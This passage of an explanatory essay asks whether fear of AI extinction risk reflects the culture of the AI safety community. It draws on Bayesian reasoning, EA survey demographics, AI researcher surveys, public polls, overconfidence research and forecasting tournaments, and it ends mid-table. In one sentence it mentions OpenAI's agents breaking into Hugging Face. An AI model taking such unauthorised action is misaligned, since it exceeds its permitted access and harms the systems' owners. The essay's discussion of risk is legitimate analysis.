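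MIRI also listed five propositions and said that giving up any one of them would make the reply's writer much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One was that companies have strong economic reasons to build systems that pursue their goals autonomously. Another was that self-improvement could feed on itself, with each doubling taking closer to weeks than years. Refuting either proposition would weaken the case for worrying about AI risk more than even a perfect description of its supporters would.

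### Earlier predictions of doom

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would be the main cause. Bombers destroyed many cities in the Second World War, but according to Palladium the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. Since then, many people have expected civilisation to end through radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming.

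Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a pattern. Intellectuals argue that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right. Some then describe how it could happen within a decade or two, using much looser assumptions, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years people lose interest, usually though no one has refuted the original argument. He calls the step from "possible in principle" to "soon" unjustified in every case, including AI.

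His essay is a useful warning about dates, but his list of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. Nuclear winter is a theory about what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Global warming is still going on. Pollution became less dangerous partly because people took the warnings seriously. Palladium credits industry with solving the problem but also mentions that most wealthy countries required the improvements by law. If warnings about AI led to a treaty and no disaster followed, a later writer could add AI to the list of false alarms. The list also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

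Seven failures, counting Baldwin's, is also a short record. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for someone who begins with no idea how often a kind of event happens. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of a success next time is 1/(*n* + 2). After seven failures that is one in nine, or 11 per cent, which would be an alarming chance of losing civilisation. Few people would start, as Laplace's rule does, by expecting half of such predictions to come true. But someone who firmly expected only one in 100 to come true would hardly change their mind after seven failures, so the record is mainly evidence against believing every confident prophecy.

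Landau-Taylor accepts some of these limits. He says that people should assess each prediction on its technical merits, that technology's destructive power keeps growing, and that we must be closer to a technological disaster than people were in 1918. But he thinks we can't infer from this whether to fear one in five years or in 500. The next decade may not settle the argument about AI either, because a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 also implies a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives until then.

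### What the insiders' worry is worth

Someone who can't judge the technical arguments can still ask how much weight to give to the worry of so many insiders. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is gravely dangerous, and an 80 per cent chance that insiders would be worried if it were. She then needs to know how likely they would be to worry if AI were safe. She can picture 1,000 possible worlds, with AI dangerous in 100 and safe in 900.

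| Probability that insiders worry if AI is safe | Dangerous worlds where they worry | Safe worlds where they worry | Chance of danger, given that they worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 180 | 80/260, or 31% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 540 | 80/620, or 13% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 720 | 80/800, or 10% |

If insiders rarely worry without good reason, their worry should roughly triple her estimate from 10 per cent. The critics' explanations all make it more likely that insiders would worry even without good reason, because the worry flatters them, suits their training or helps them fit in with their friends. If the critics are largely right, her estimate should rise only to 13 per cent. If insiders are just as likely to worry in a safe world as in a dangerous one, their worry is not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 10 per cent. To lower it, she would need evidence that AI is safe or reason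 to think that insiders worry more when there is less danger.

A successful cultural explanation therefore weakens the insiders' testimony but does not affect the rest of the case. If our listener thinks there is a 13 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and she learns of an event that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, her estimate should rise to 31 per cent. She would have reached the same figure by trusting the insiders. She has to be able to check the event without relying on them, or she will be counting their worry twice.

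The numbers in the example are invented, and the listener's starting estimate affects the result more than the testimony does. A listener who starts at 0.1 per cent reaches only 0.4 per cent, even if she considers the insiders as reliable as in the table's top row. Two people who agree on how reliable Silicon Valley insiders are can therefore still disagree greatly about AI risk.

In Talking Points Memo, Marshall calls the popular versions of effective altruism, Rationalism and longtermism a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and says it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many doomers come from that world. But he says the absurdity of those ideas does not mean that "AI is fine".

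### The same test for everyone else

Accelerationists' reassurances are weak evidence by this standard. Suppose that people who invest in AI would call it safe with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.85 if it weren't, because they have money at stake either way. A listener who starts out 90 per cent confident that AI is safe should become only 91 per cent confident after hearing them. Huang would have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown however dangerous AI was, because his customers would presumably buy fewer chips. None of this shows that he or Andreessen is wrong. Mechanize's business also depends on people wanting automation, but that doesn't change the difference it points out between training and natural selection.

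Critics' backgrounds can also shape their views of AI risk. Cegłowski says on Idle Words that people living under communism heard the same arguments about saving future humanity, as an excuse for why everything was broken and nobody was comfortable. Someone with that experience might distrust anybody who asks for sacrifices on behalf of the distant future, including people who are right. Researchers in AI ethics compete with the AI safety community for money and attention. Writers and professors have reasons to hope that machines will never match them. Turing predicted in 1951 that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, though he thought this fear was probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

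These explanations don't simply cancel out, because circumstances shape some people's opinions more than others'. Testimony is most valuable when it goes against what we would expect from the speaker's position. Hinton helped to invent the technology he now warns about, and he would presumably prefer to have invented something harmless. A venture capitalist who campaigned for a ban would be worth hearing for the same reason, and so would a Berkeley Rationalist who decided that AI was safe. Barnett and colleagues come fairly close to that Rationalist, but they now run a company, which may give them an interest in reaching that conclusion.

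## Who worries about AI, inside the field and outside it

How much the insiders' worry should count depends partly on who else shares it. Critics usually describe the AI safety community as young, male, white, technically trained and gathered around San Francisco, which is roughly right, though the evidence for some parts is thin. Most American adults tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, contrary to many critics' assumption that hardly anyone outside the community is worried. The community differs from other people mainly in how high it ranks the danger.

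### The Effective Altruism Survey

Nobody has a list of everyone in the AI safety community. The best regular data describe a related group, respondents to the Effective Altruism Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. The 2,078 respondents in 2024 had an average age of 32.4, up from 27.4 in 2014, and fewer than a quarter were students.

| Year | People who gave their gender | Men | Women | White |
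|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% |

The proportion of men in the movement has hardly changed since 2018, while the proportion of white people has slowly fallen. People who joined recently were about 28 on average when they first got involved, although the movement has a reputation for recruiting undergraduates.

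Effective altruists are well educated. Of the 1,652 survey respondents who named a university, almost 30 per cent had attended one of the world's top 25. The most common was Oxford, followed by Cambridge and Harvard, none of which is in California. In recent rounds of the survey, most respondents lived outside the United States. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and only 7 per cent called themselves libertarians, fewer than Silicon Valley's reputation would suggest.

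The organisations that work on AI risk are more geographically concentrated than the people who worry about it. Yudkowsky's institute, the training programme MATS, and the research group AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future, are all in Berkeley. A student in Oxford or Berlin can become worried about AI without visiting California, but may have to move there to work on the problem.

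Effective altruists are also only a rough stand-in for the AI safety community. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises 2024 answers from about 1,850 respondents. Around 70 per cent rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, but about as many said the same of global health and poverty. The Rationalist side of the community is probably more male. Men have usually made up about four-fifths or more of respondents in reader surveys of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog.

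In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race went to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and described them as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". This is one writer's impression of one small crowd, in the city where critics would most expect to find a crowd like this.

### Compared with the rest of computing

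A group that recruits from computer science will be mostly male even if its beliefs have nothing to do with gender. Federal labour statistics show that women hold roughly a quarter of American computing jobs, close to their 26 per cent share of respondents to the Effective Altruism Survey. The match may be partly luck, because many effective altruists work in fields where women are better represented. Still, effective altruists are no more male than the computing profession, which counts against the view that male psychology produces the fear of AI.

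Effective altruists resemble the computing profession less closely in age and race. The typical American computing worker is about 40, and more than a fifth are Asian, compared with 10 per cent of the effective altruists who stated their race. Some of the racial gap arises because many respondents live in European countries with fewer Asian residents than California. Effective altruists' youth is harder to explain away. A movement that asks people to change careers will tend to attract people who are early in theirs, though critics may reasonably say that this supports their argument.

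*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that White and Asian, English-speaking men dominate AI research as a whole, and that AI researchers tend to be much wealthier than most of humanity. Critics describe the AI safety community in nearly the same terms, but they conclude that it exaggerates AI's dangers. The paper instead argues that people who have always gained from new technology may produce evidence that plays up AI's benefits and neglects its harms. If privilege can explain both too much fear of a technology and too little, we can't use it to predict which will occur.

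### Who doesn't answer

Surveys like these reach people who choose to fill them in. Rethink Priorities warns in *Demographics* that many effective altruists don't take part, and that the proportion who don't probably varies between groups. It can't correct for this properly because nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, but it suspects that people who are only loosely involved are underrepresented.

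The effect can be large. In a hypothetical movement of 10,000 people, 1,000 are deeply involved. Half of the deeply involved answer a survey, and a tenth of the others do. If 80 per cent of the deeply involved and 40 per cent of the others consider AI a top priority, the true figure for the movement would be 44 per cent, but the survey result would be 54 per cent.

The number of survey respondents who gave their gender fell by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024. In every political group, more than 70 per cent of 2022 respondents couldn't be matched with a reply two years later. Some had presumably left the movement after its scandals, while others ignored the survey or answered without logging in. The survey also misses the many researchers who worry about AI and have never thought of themselves as effective altruists.

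Ballan reports that in the 2024 answers, engagement with the movement predicted people's priorities far better than anything else, which offers a clue about causes. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher, while less engaged ones cared more about climate change and global poverty. Women and non-binary people rated climate change, mental health and poverty somewhat higher than men did, but these differences were small compared with those linked to engagement. Respondents who deferred more to mainstream experts prioritised AI less.

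This result fits the argument from insularity better than any theory about young men. But a single survey can't show whether people absorb the movement's priorities as they spend more time in it, or whether people who already fear AI become more involved because they have found a place to work on it.

In another survey, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, found effective altruists lukewarm about longtermist causes, even though almost all the respondents were highly engaged in the movement. In the discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio's researchers added that respondents had expected the community to be keener on those causes than it was. The two organisations surveyed the same movement within a few years of each other but reached different conclusions about what its most committed members want, possibly because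 they found respondents in different ways.

### What AI researchers think

AI researchers are a better test of whether the worry is confined to this community, because most of them publish at ordinary scientific conferences.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest survey, in December 2024, invited people at 19,874 email addresses who had published in 2023 in a leading journal or at one of five leading conferences. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures.

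One question was how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the average was 18.3 per cent because a minority gave much higher numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Evan Hubinger's estimate is therefore fairly ordinary among people who publish AI research, although his was for everybody dying within the next ten years.

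*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) first reported the previous round, which had 2,778 respondents and a median of 5 per cent. The median has since doubled, but opinion seems to have shifted towards worry by less than that. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them move up to the next one. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents had already given at least a 10 per cent chance in 2023, depending on the wording.

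Leaders of the AI safety community are more pessimistic still. Before a summit for them in February 2026, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The questions weren't identical, but the gap between 10 and 25 per cent is probably real. Even so, someone who considers 25 per cent absurd would probably consider 10 per cent absurd too.

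### How far to trust the survey

The low response rate is a weakness, since worried researchers may be keener to answer questions about catastrophe. If people who put the chance at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 34 per cent instead of 51. If they were five times as likely, it would be 17 per cent. That is still about one AI researcher in six, which is far more people than live in Berkeley's shared houses.

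The survey could also understate how worried researchers are. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found respondents. Interviews suggest that staff at these companies take the more dramatic scenarios more seriously than academics do.

Wording is a bigger problem. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the middle estimate for an even chance was 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later, even though the two questions sound almost the same. Estimates this sensitive to phrasing can't be precise, and that presumably applies to the extinction estimates too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection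 and anchoring (the pull of a number someone has just heard) among the standard faults of expert surveys.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 round. Critics can add that AI Impacts, which chose the questions, belongs to the Berkeley community that shares the worry. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, answers the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks that misunderstandings, perhaps partly due to her own brief descriptions, have made the survey look less robust than it is. AI Impacts' ties to that community are a reason to read the questions carefully, but thousands of people outside it answered them.

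### Worried, hopeful and divided

Many researchers who think AI could end in catastrophe also expect it to do good. In the 2023 round, 59 per cent of those who leaned towards pessimism still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes. In October 2026 the technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half also expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. With so few respondents, any of the Cybernews percentages could easily be off by ten points.

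AI researchers disagree about how fast the technology should develop. AI Impacts asked them which pace over the next five years would make them most hopeful about the future. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who wanted it much slower had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. These answers date from 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the Cybernews survey, almost four in ten researchers wanted companies to slow down work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it.

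Researchers who study AI's dangers have also given their views through the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous judgements, see how the others answered and then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 people from many countries for one such study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the panel saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. This is a much milder claim than Hubinger's similar figure, because the threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough cyber attack could cause those losses without killing anybody. The panel was large, but people who study a danger for a living are more likely than others to think it matters.

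### Companies and universities

The sharpest division among researchers may be between people who build the most advanced systems and people who study AI at universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

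Twenty of the 25 researchers said that one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI is that it could improve itself by doing AI research, and only two clearly rejected the idea that this could happen. They disagreed about how close it was. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from better coding to better research. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles, such as the difficulty of telling a brilliant idea from a merely plausible one before anybody has tried it.

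Researchers at companies and universities also face different social pressures. Everyone interviewed at a leading company said that colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI and that management encouraged these discussions. At universities the subject could be embarrassing. One doctoral student said that people who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the same ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A professor explained that academics treat scepticism as a sign of competence, so someone who doesn't criticise seems to know too little.

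Each side tried to explain why the other was wrong. Company researchers said they had watched the technology improve from the inside and had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Sceptics answered that companies depend on investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Some company staff also admitted that the strongest believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a divide even if nobody changed their mind after being hired.

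Field and colleagues call this a schism between Silicon Valley and academia. The employer may matter more than the place, though, because their participants included academics from Berkeley and Stanford, who live in the same region as the company staff. Remarks about other countries suggest that place still matters a little. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted useful products to sell. Participants with experience of Germany and Britain described similar scepticism there.

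These are the impressions of a few people. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven agreed to talk. They found ten of the 25 through personal recommendations and contacts made at MATS. Krueger also runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The interviews are much better evidence of why people disagree than of how many take each side.

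AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, offers a larger but older comparison between regions. Researchers from Asia gave a middle estimate of about 30 years for machines that outperform people at every task, while those from North America gave about 74. The question was about timing, not danger, but if Californian culture were the main source of belief in powerful AI, the North Americans should have expected it sooner than the Asian researchers did.

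### Staff who speak up

In July 2026, some AI company employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", so concern among staff about the speed of development was public two months before Jacob Coxon resigned. The letter doesn't show how common that concern is, because employees who disagree don't sign and some who agree are afraid to.

The newsletter thezvi, whose writer shares the worry, describes another attempt to record their views. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published interviews with current and former staff about the danger of extinction. Most were with people who had already left, which the newsletter attributes to a company culture that discourages current employees from talking. The newsletter also gives an example from chip design, a field critics don't usually have in mind when they talk about doomers. It reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google,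 where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought progress was already too fast.

### Most Americans see a risk

In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it would probably become too advanced for people to control. The poll was taken almost a year before Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face, so those events didn't cause these results.

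Politico commissioned another poll in the week after Coxon resigned. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results by party, which it says is based on how people voted in 2024.

| View of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will almost certainly happen | 17% | 17% | 17% |
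| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Total | 63% | 61% | 72% |

Коммерсантъ's *Politico*, a Russian report on these answers, correctly gives 63 per cent as the share who see a real risk. The summary above The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) loosely describes about two-thirds as warning of a "moderate" risk, although only 26 per cent chose that answer and the rest of that group chose something worse.

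Most voters in both parties say that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but the parties differ more on policy. Forty-eight per cent of all adults wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Democrats favoured a pause by 58 per cent to 28, while Republicans favoured one by only 44 to 40.

David Shor, a Democratic pollster, published similar figures that autumn. According to thezvi, 64 per cent of voters told Shor it was very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. A voter could agree with that statement without expecting AI to do any harm. NDTV cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 83 per cent of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its question combined two different policies, so the 83 per cent could include people who only want labels on fake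 videos.

These polls are worded too differently to show a trend. But pollsters with different questions, methods and clients all found majorities, so it is hard to argue that one badly phrased question produced them.

Ordinary Americans may be more worried than AI researchers. Only 26 per cent of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 25 per cent or more. People who tell YouGov that the destruction of humanity is "likely" presumably mean a chance above 25 per cent, though they may not have a number in mind.

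The public's agreement is evidence that people can find the danger believable without having a computer science degree, earning a large salary or living in Berkeley. It isn't independent evidence that the danger is real, because most people know about AI from films, news reports and their own use of chatbots, and much of the news in September 2026 came from the insiders whose judgement is in dispute.

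### Experts are more hopeful than the public

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the American public, according to a study published in 2025 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Portfolio reports that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. This suggests that technical training does not cause the fear of AI, since experts would then be more pessimistic than everyone else.

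Pew asked about AI's effects in general, so an expert could expect AI to cure diseases and still see a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The public may have been thinking mostly of jobs and fake videos. But the result conflicts with the simple picture in which engineers are frightened and the public is calm.

Pew also found that women were less hopeful about AI than men, both among experts and in the general public. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men expected a positive effect, compared with 36 per cent of women. Yet men dominate both the AI safety community and the wider industry, which suggests that worrying about AI is distinct from joining the AI safety movement. The women in Pew's study may have been worried about different harms from those the movement focuses on.

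Age and income are harder to assess. The Blaze noted that Politico's results didn't show how opinion varied by age, sex or financial class, and Politico hadn't answered The Blaze's questions before the article was published. So the poll can't show whether young or wealthy Americans are more afraid of extinction than others. Critics who say that youth or wealth causes the fear need that comparison, but nobody on either side seems to have made much use of one.

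Pew asked a broader question in 25 countries and published the results in 2025. Half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. South Korea has a large technology industry and Italy a fairly small one, so living near the industry doesn't seem to explain public concern. But the question didn't mention extinction, and people could have been concerned about many other things, such as privacy or the use of AI for homework.

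### Agreeing and giving priority

Polls show that Americans widely believe AI could destroy humanity, but the polls don't show that Americans make preventing this a high priority. When Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters in autumn 2026, AI came 22nd, about level with crime. By his measure, AI's importance had risen as much in the preceding week as in the whole previous year.

People can expect the end of humanity and still put 21 other things first, just as they know they will die but seldom mention it to pollsters as an issue. Some of them probably don't mean it very literally, since choosing "somewhat likely" on a screen takes no effort and many who do so have never thought about the subject before. In the YouGov poll, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. Others may mean it but see nothing that they or their government could do,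 or may be too busy with rent and illness.

AI researchers show a milder version of the same pattern. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 per cent thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent said it of a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10 per cent, because a person can think a risk is real and still worry more about something else. However, 72 per cent of those in AI Impacts' survey wanted more research on AI safety, which means that many researchers who wouldn't put the danger first still think it gets too little attention.

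Among effective altruists, by contrast, about 70 per cent call AI risk a top or near-top priority. Critics who call this community unusual are therefore right about how highly it ranks the risk. But much of the American public and a good part of the AI research profession also believe that AI could kill everyone, so a cultural explanation of that belief has to account for them too. Far fewer people leave a well-paid job over the risk or give most of their donations to reducing it, and culture could well explain more of that behaviour.

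The ranking also depends on factors other than the size of the danger. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance might still put it below poverty if they think nothing will reduce the risk, or if they care much more about people alive now than about future generations. Ballan reports that effective altruists who accept longtermism, or who favour actions with a small chance of a very large benefit, give AI risk a higher priority. These are partly differences in values, which no survey of AI researchers could settle.

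Political campaigners have begun to address the gap between fears of extinction and voters' more immediate worries about AI. Transformer reports that people in the AI safety community have long feared that talking about ordinary problems such as job losses would push extinction off the agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the publication that voters feel those problems now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In Shor's poll, 80 per cent of voters thought that AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years. Whatever their own reasons, politicians who want to slow AI down could probably win more votes by talking about jobs than about extinction.

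## Whether youth, wealth and technical training lead to misplaced confidence

Critics who point out that people in the AI safety community are young, well paid and technically trained usually mean that they trust their own judgement too much. Researchers have studied whether each of these traits leads to overconfidence, but in other groups. The community has also published many forecasts with dates attached, which are a more direct test of whether it is overconfident.

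In 2008 the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating how well you did, wrongly thinking you did better than other people, and being too sure that your answer is right. A young engineer who thinks his friends are the best people to save humanity may be overrating them compared with others. Someone who calls extinction 99 per cent certain may be too sure of an answer. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent could be far too high, but it is an odd example of excessive certainty because it leaves a large chance that extinction won't happen.

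Psychologists test calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, across many answers. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events she calls 70 per cent likely will happen. A single forecast of extinction can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

### Youth

Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg were both 19 when they started their companies, and stories like theirs have encouraged investors to trust young founders. Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, tested that belief against American government records. The sample included more than 2.7 million founders whose companies went on to hire at least one person, according to NBER's *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*. Their average age when they started was 42. Founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 companies averaged 45, and the results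 were similar in high technology and in places known for start-ups. Founders who had already worked in the same industry were much more likely to succeed.

This is very good evidence against the idea that young people make the best founders, but it doesn't show that young founders are overconfident. Older founders may do better because they have savings and know potential customers. Running a company is also a different skill from judging the probability of an unprecedented event.

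Research on age and calibration gives critics less support. "Overconfidence over the lifespan", a 2017 paper by Julia Prims and Don Moore, found little sign that younger people overrated their performance, either in absolute terms or relative to other people. Older people were more certain that their answers were right, but only when they were asked in some ways. If anything, this suggests that older believers in AI risk are more likely than younger ones to be too certain.

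Anecdotes offer evidence both for and against a link between youth and misplaced confidence. Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the parody about machines bigger than humans, collected some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early predictions in a 2022 forum post. In 2001, when Yudkowsky was 21, his institute expected to produce an AI more intelligent than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. But Geoffrey Hinton was 68 when he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten, and hospitals still need radiologists.

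### Wealth

The evidence on social class is more favourable to the critics. *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals* (Belmi, Neale and colleagues, 2019) reported four studies totalling 152,661 people, nearly all of them small business owners in Mexico who had applied for loans. The lender gave them a flashcard memory game and asked how they thought they had done compared with others. Applicants with more education, more income and a higher opinion of their social standing were more likely to overestimate their rank.

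In the last study, 236 American students took a trivia quiz and guessed how they had done. A week later they did a mock job interview on video, and more than 900 people recruited online rated their competence. Students from higher social classes did no better on the quiz but thought they had, and the judges found the overconfident students more competent. Pacific Standard's *How Overconfidence Among the Upper Classes Is Hampering Social Mobility* quotes Belmi's explanation that middle-class families teach children to express their opinions confidently "even when they lack accurate knowledge", while working-class families teach humility.

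The four studies agree, but a sample of 150,000 can detect a difference too small to matter much. If the correlation between class and overconfidence were 0.1, for example, and you picked two people at random, the one from the higher class would be the more overconfident about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Short tests can also make sensible people look overconfident. If richer applicants usually do better at such games, some who had a bad day will have guessed too high because they usually do well. The student study is less open to this objection, since the richer students did no better.

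Many people in the AI safety community went to famous universities and earn a lot, so they may overrate themselves somewhat. The judges' mistake may matter more than the students', because it suggests that senators and journalists could take a fluent Oxford graduate more seriously than his evidence deserves. They could make the same mistake about the fluent people who reassure them, many of whom are much richer.

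These studies contain no evidence that confidence makes people afraid. People who overrate their abilities might think they can control a dangerous machine. Overconfidence would then be a clearer reason to worry about the executives who build AI than to dismiss the employees who want them to stop.

### Technical training

Engineers promise in their professional codes to put the public's safety first. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, asked whether engineering education encourages this commitment. She surveyed more than 300 engineering students at a large state school, an elite technical school, a liberal arts college and an engineering-only college, according to NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an article in an American engineers' magazine. The students answered every year for four years and again 18 months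 after graduating.

The engineering students' interest in public welfare fell during their degrees and did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. The students said their courses put less weight on ethics and the consequences of technology than on mathematics and science. EdTech Magazine (2013) reports that Cech attributes the decline to how teachers frame engineering problems, often treating anything non-technical as irrelevant.

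Four colleges can't represent every engineering course, and students of other subjects may also become less idealistic as they approach the job market. Later research found a milder pattern. Angela Bielefeldt and Nathan Canney (2016) followed engineering students at five institutions and measured how responsible they felt for helping society through their work. Fifty-seven per cent hardly changed, 23 per cent became less concerned and 20 per cent more concerned. Those who became less concerned had started with unusually high scores, so some of their decline may just have been a return to more typical scores.

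Cech measured concern for other people, not confidence. Her results would help explain why an engineer releases a risky product without thinking about who might get hurt, as Jacob Coxon accused his employers of doing. They fit poorly with people who give up a career to prevent a catastrophe. A critic could answer that someone can care about humanity in general and still lose interest in actual people's housing or wages, but Cech's survey wasn't designed to detect that.

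None of these researchers sampled the AI safety community. Applying their results to it means assuming that a pattern found among Mexican shopkeepers or American undergraduates also holds for people who chose an unusual career and often read about cognitive biases in their spare time. That reading may have improved their judgement or only convinced them that it is good. Their forecasts are better evidence of whether their confidence is misplaced.

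### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

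The forecasters worked first alone, then in teams from their own group, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people more accurate. About four in ten of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, as had about one in ten of the superforecasters, so the tournament partly compared the community critics have in mind with skilled outsiders.

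According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion had hardly reduced this roughly eightfold gap. If each group had given the other's estimate as much weight as its own and taken the geometric mean of the odds, both would have ended up at about 1 per cent.

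Stubbornness may explain some of this, but the institute looked for other reasons in a second project, published in 2024. It had 22 people with opposing views spend weeks studying each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent. The median for the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, was 0.12 per cent. The two groups understood each other's arguments quite well and didn't disagree very much about what would happen by 2030.

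They disagreed more about their starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the fact that threats to a whole species are rare. They expected change to be slow enough for people to react, and wanted strong evidence to change their minds. The worried group thought that machines more capable than people would be so new that the past was a poor guide. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the two groups' medians were much closer, at about 30 and 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics therefore thought the idea was very unlikely to happen this century, but not absurd.

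### Checking the forecasts

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
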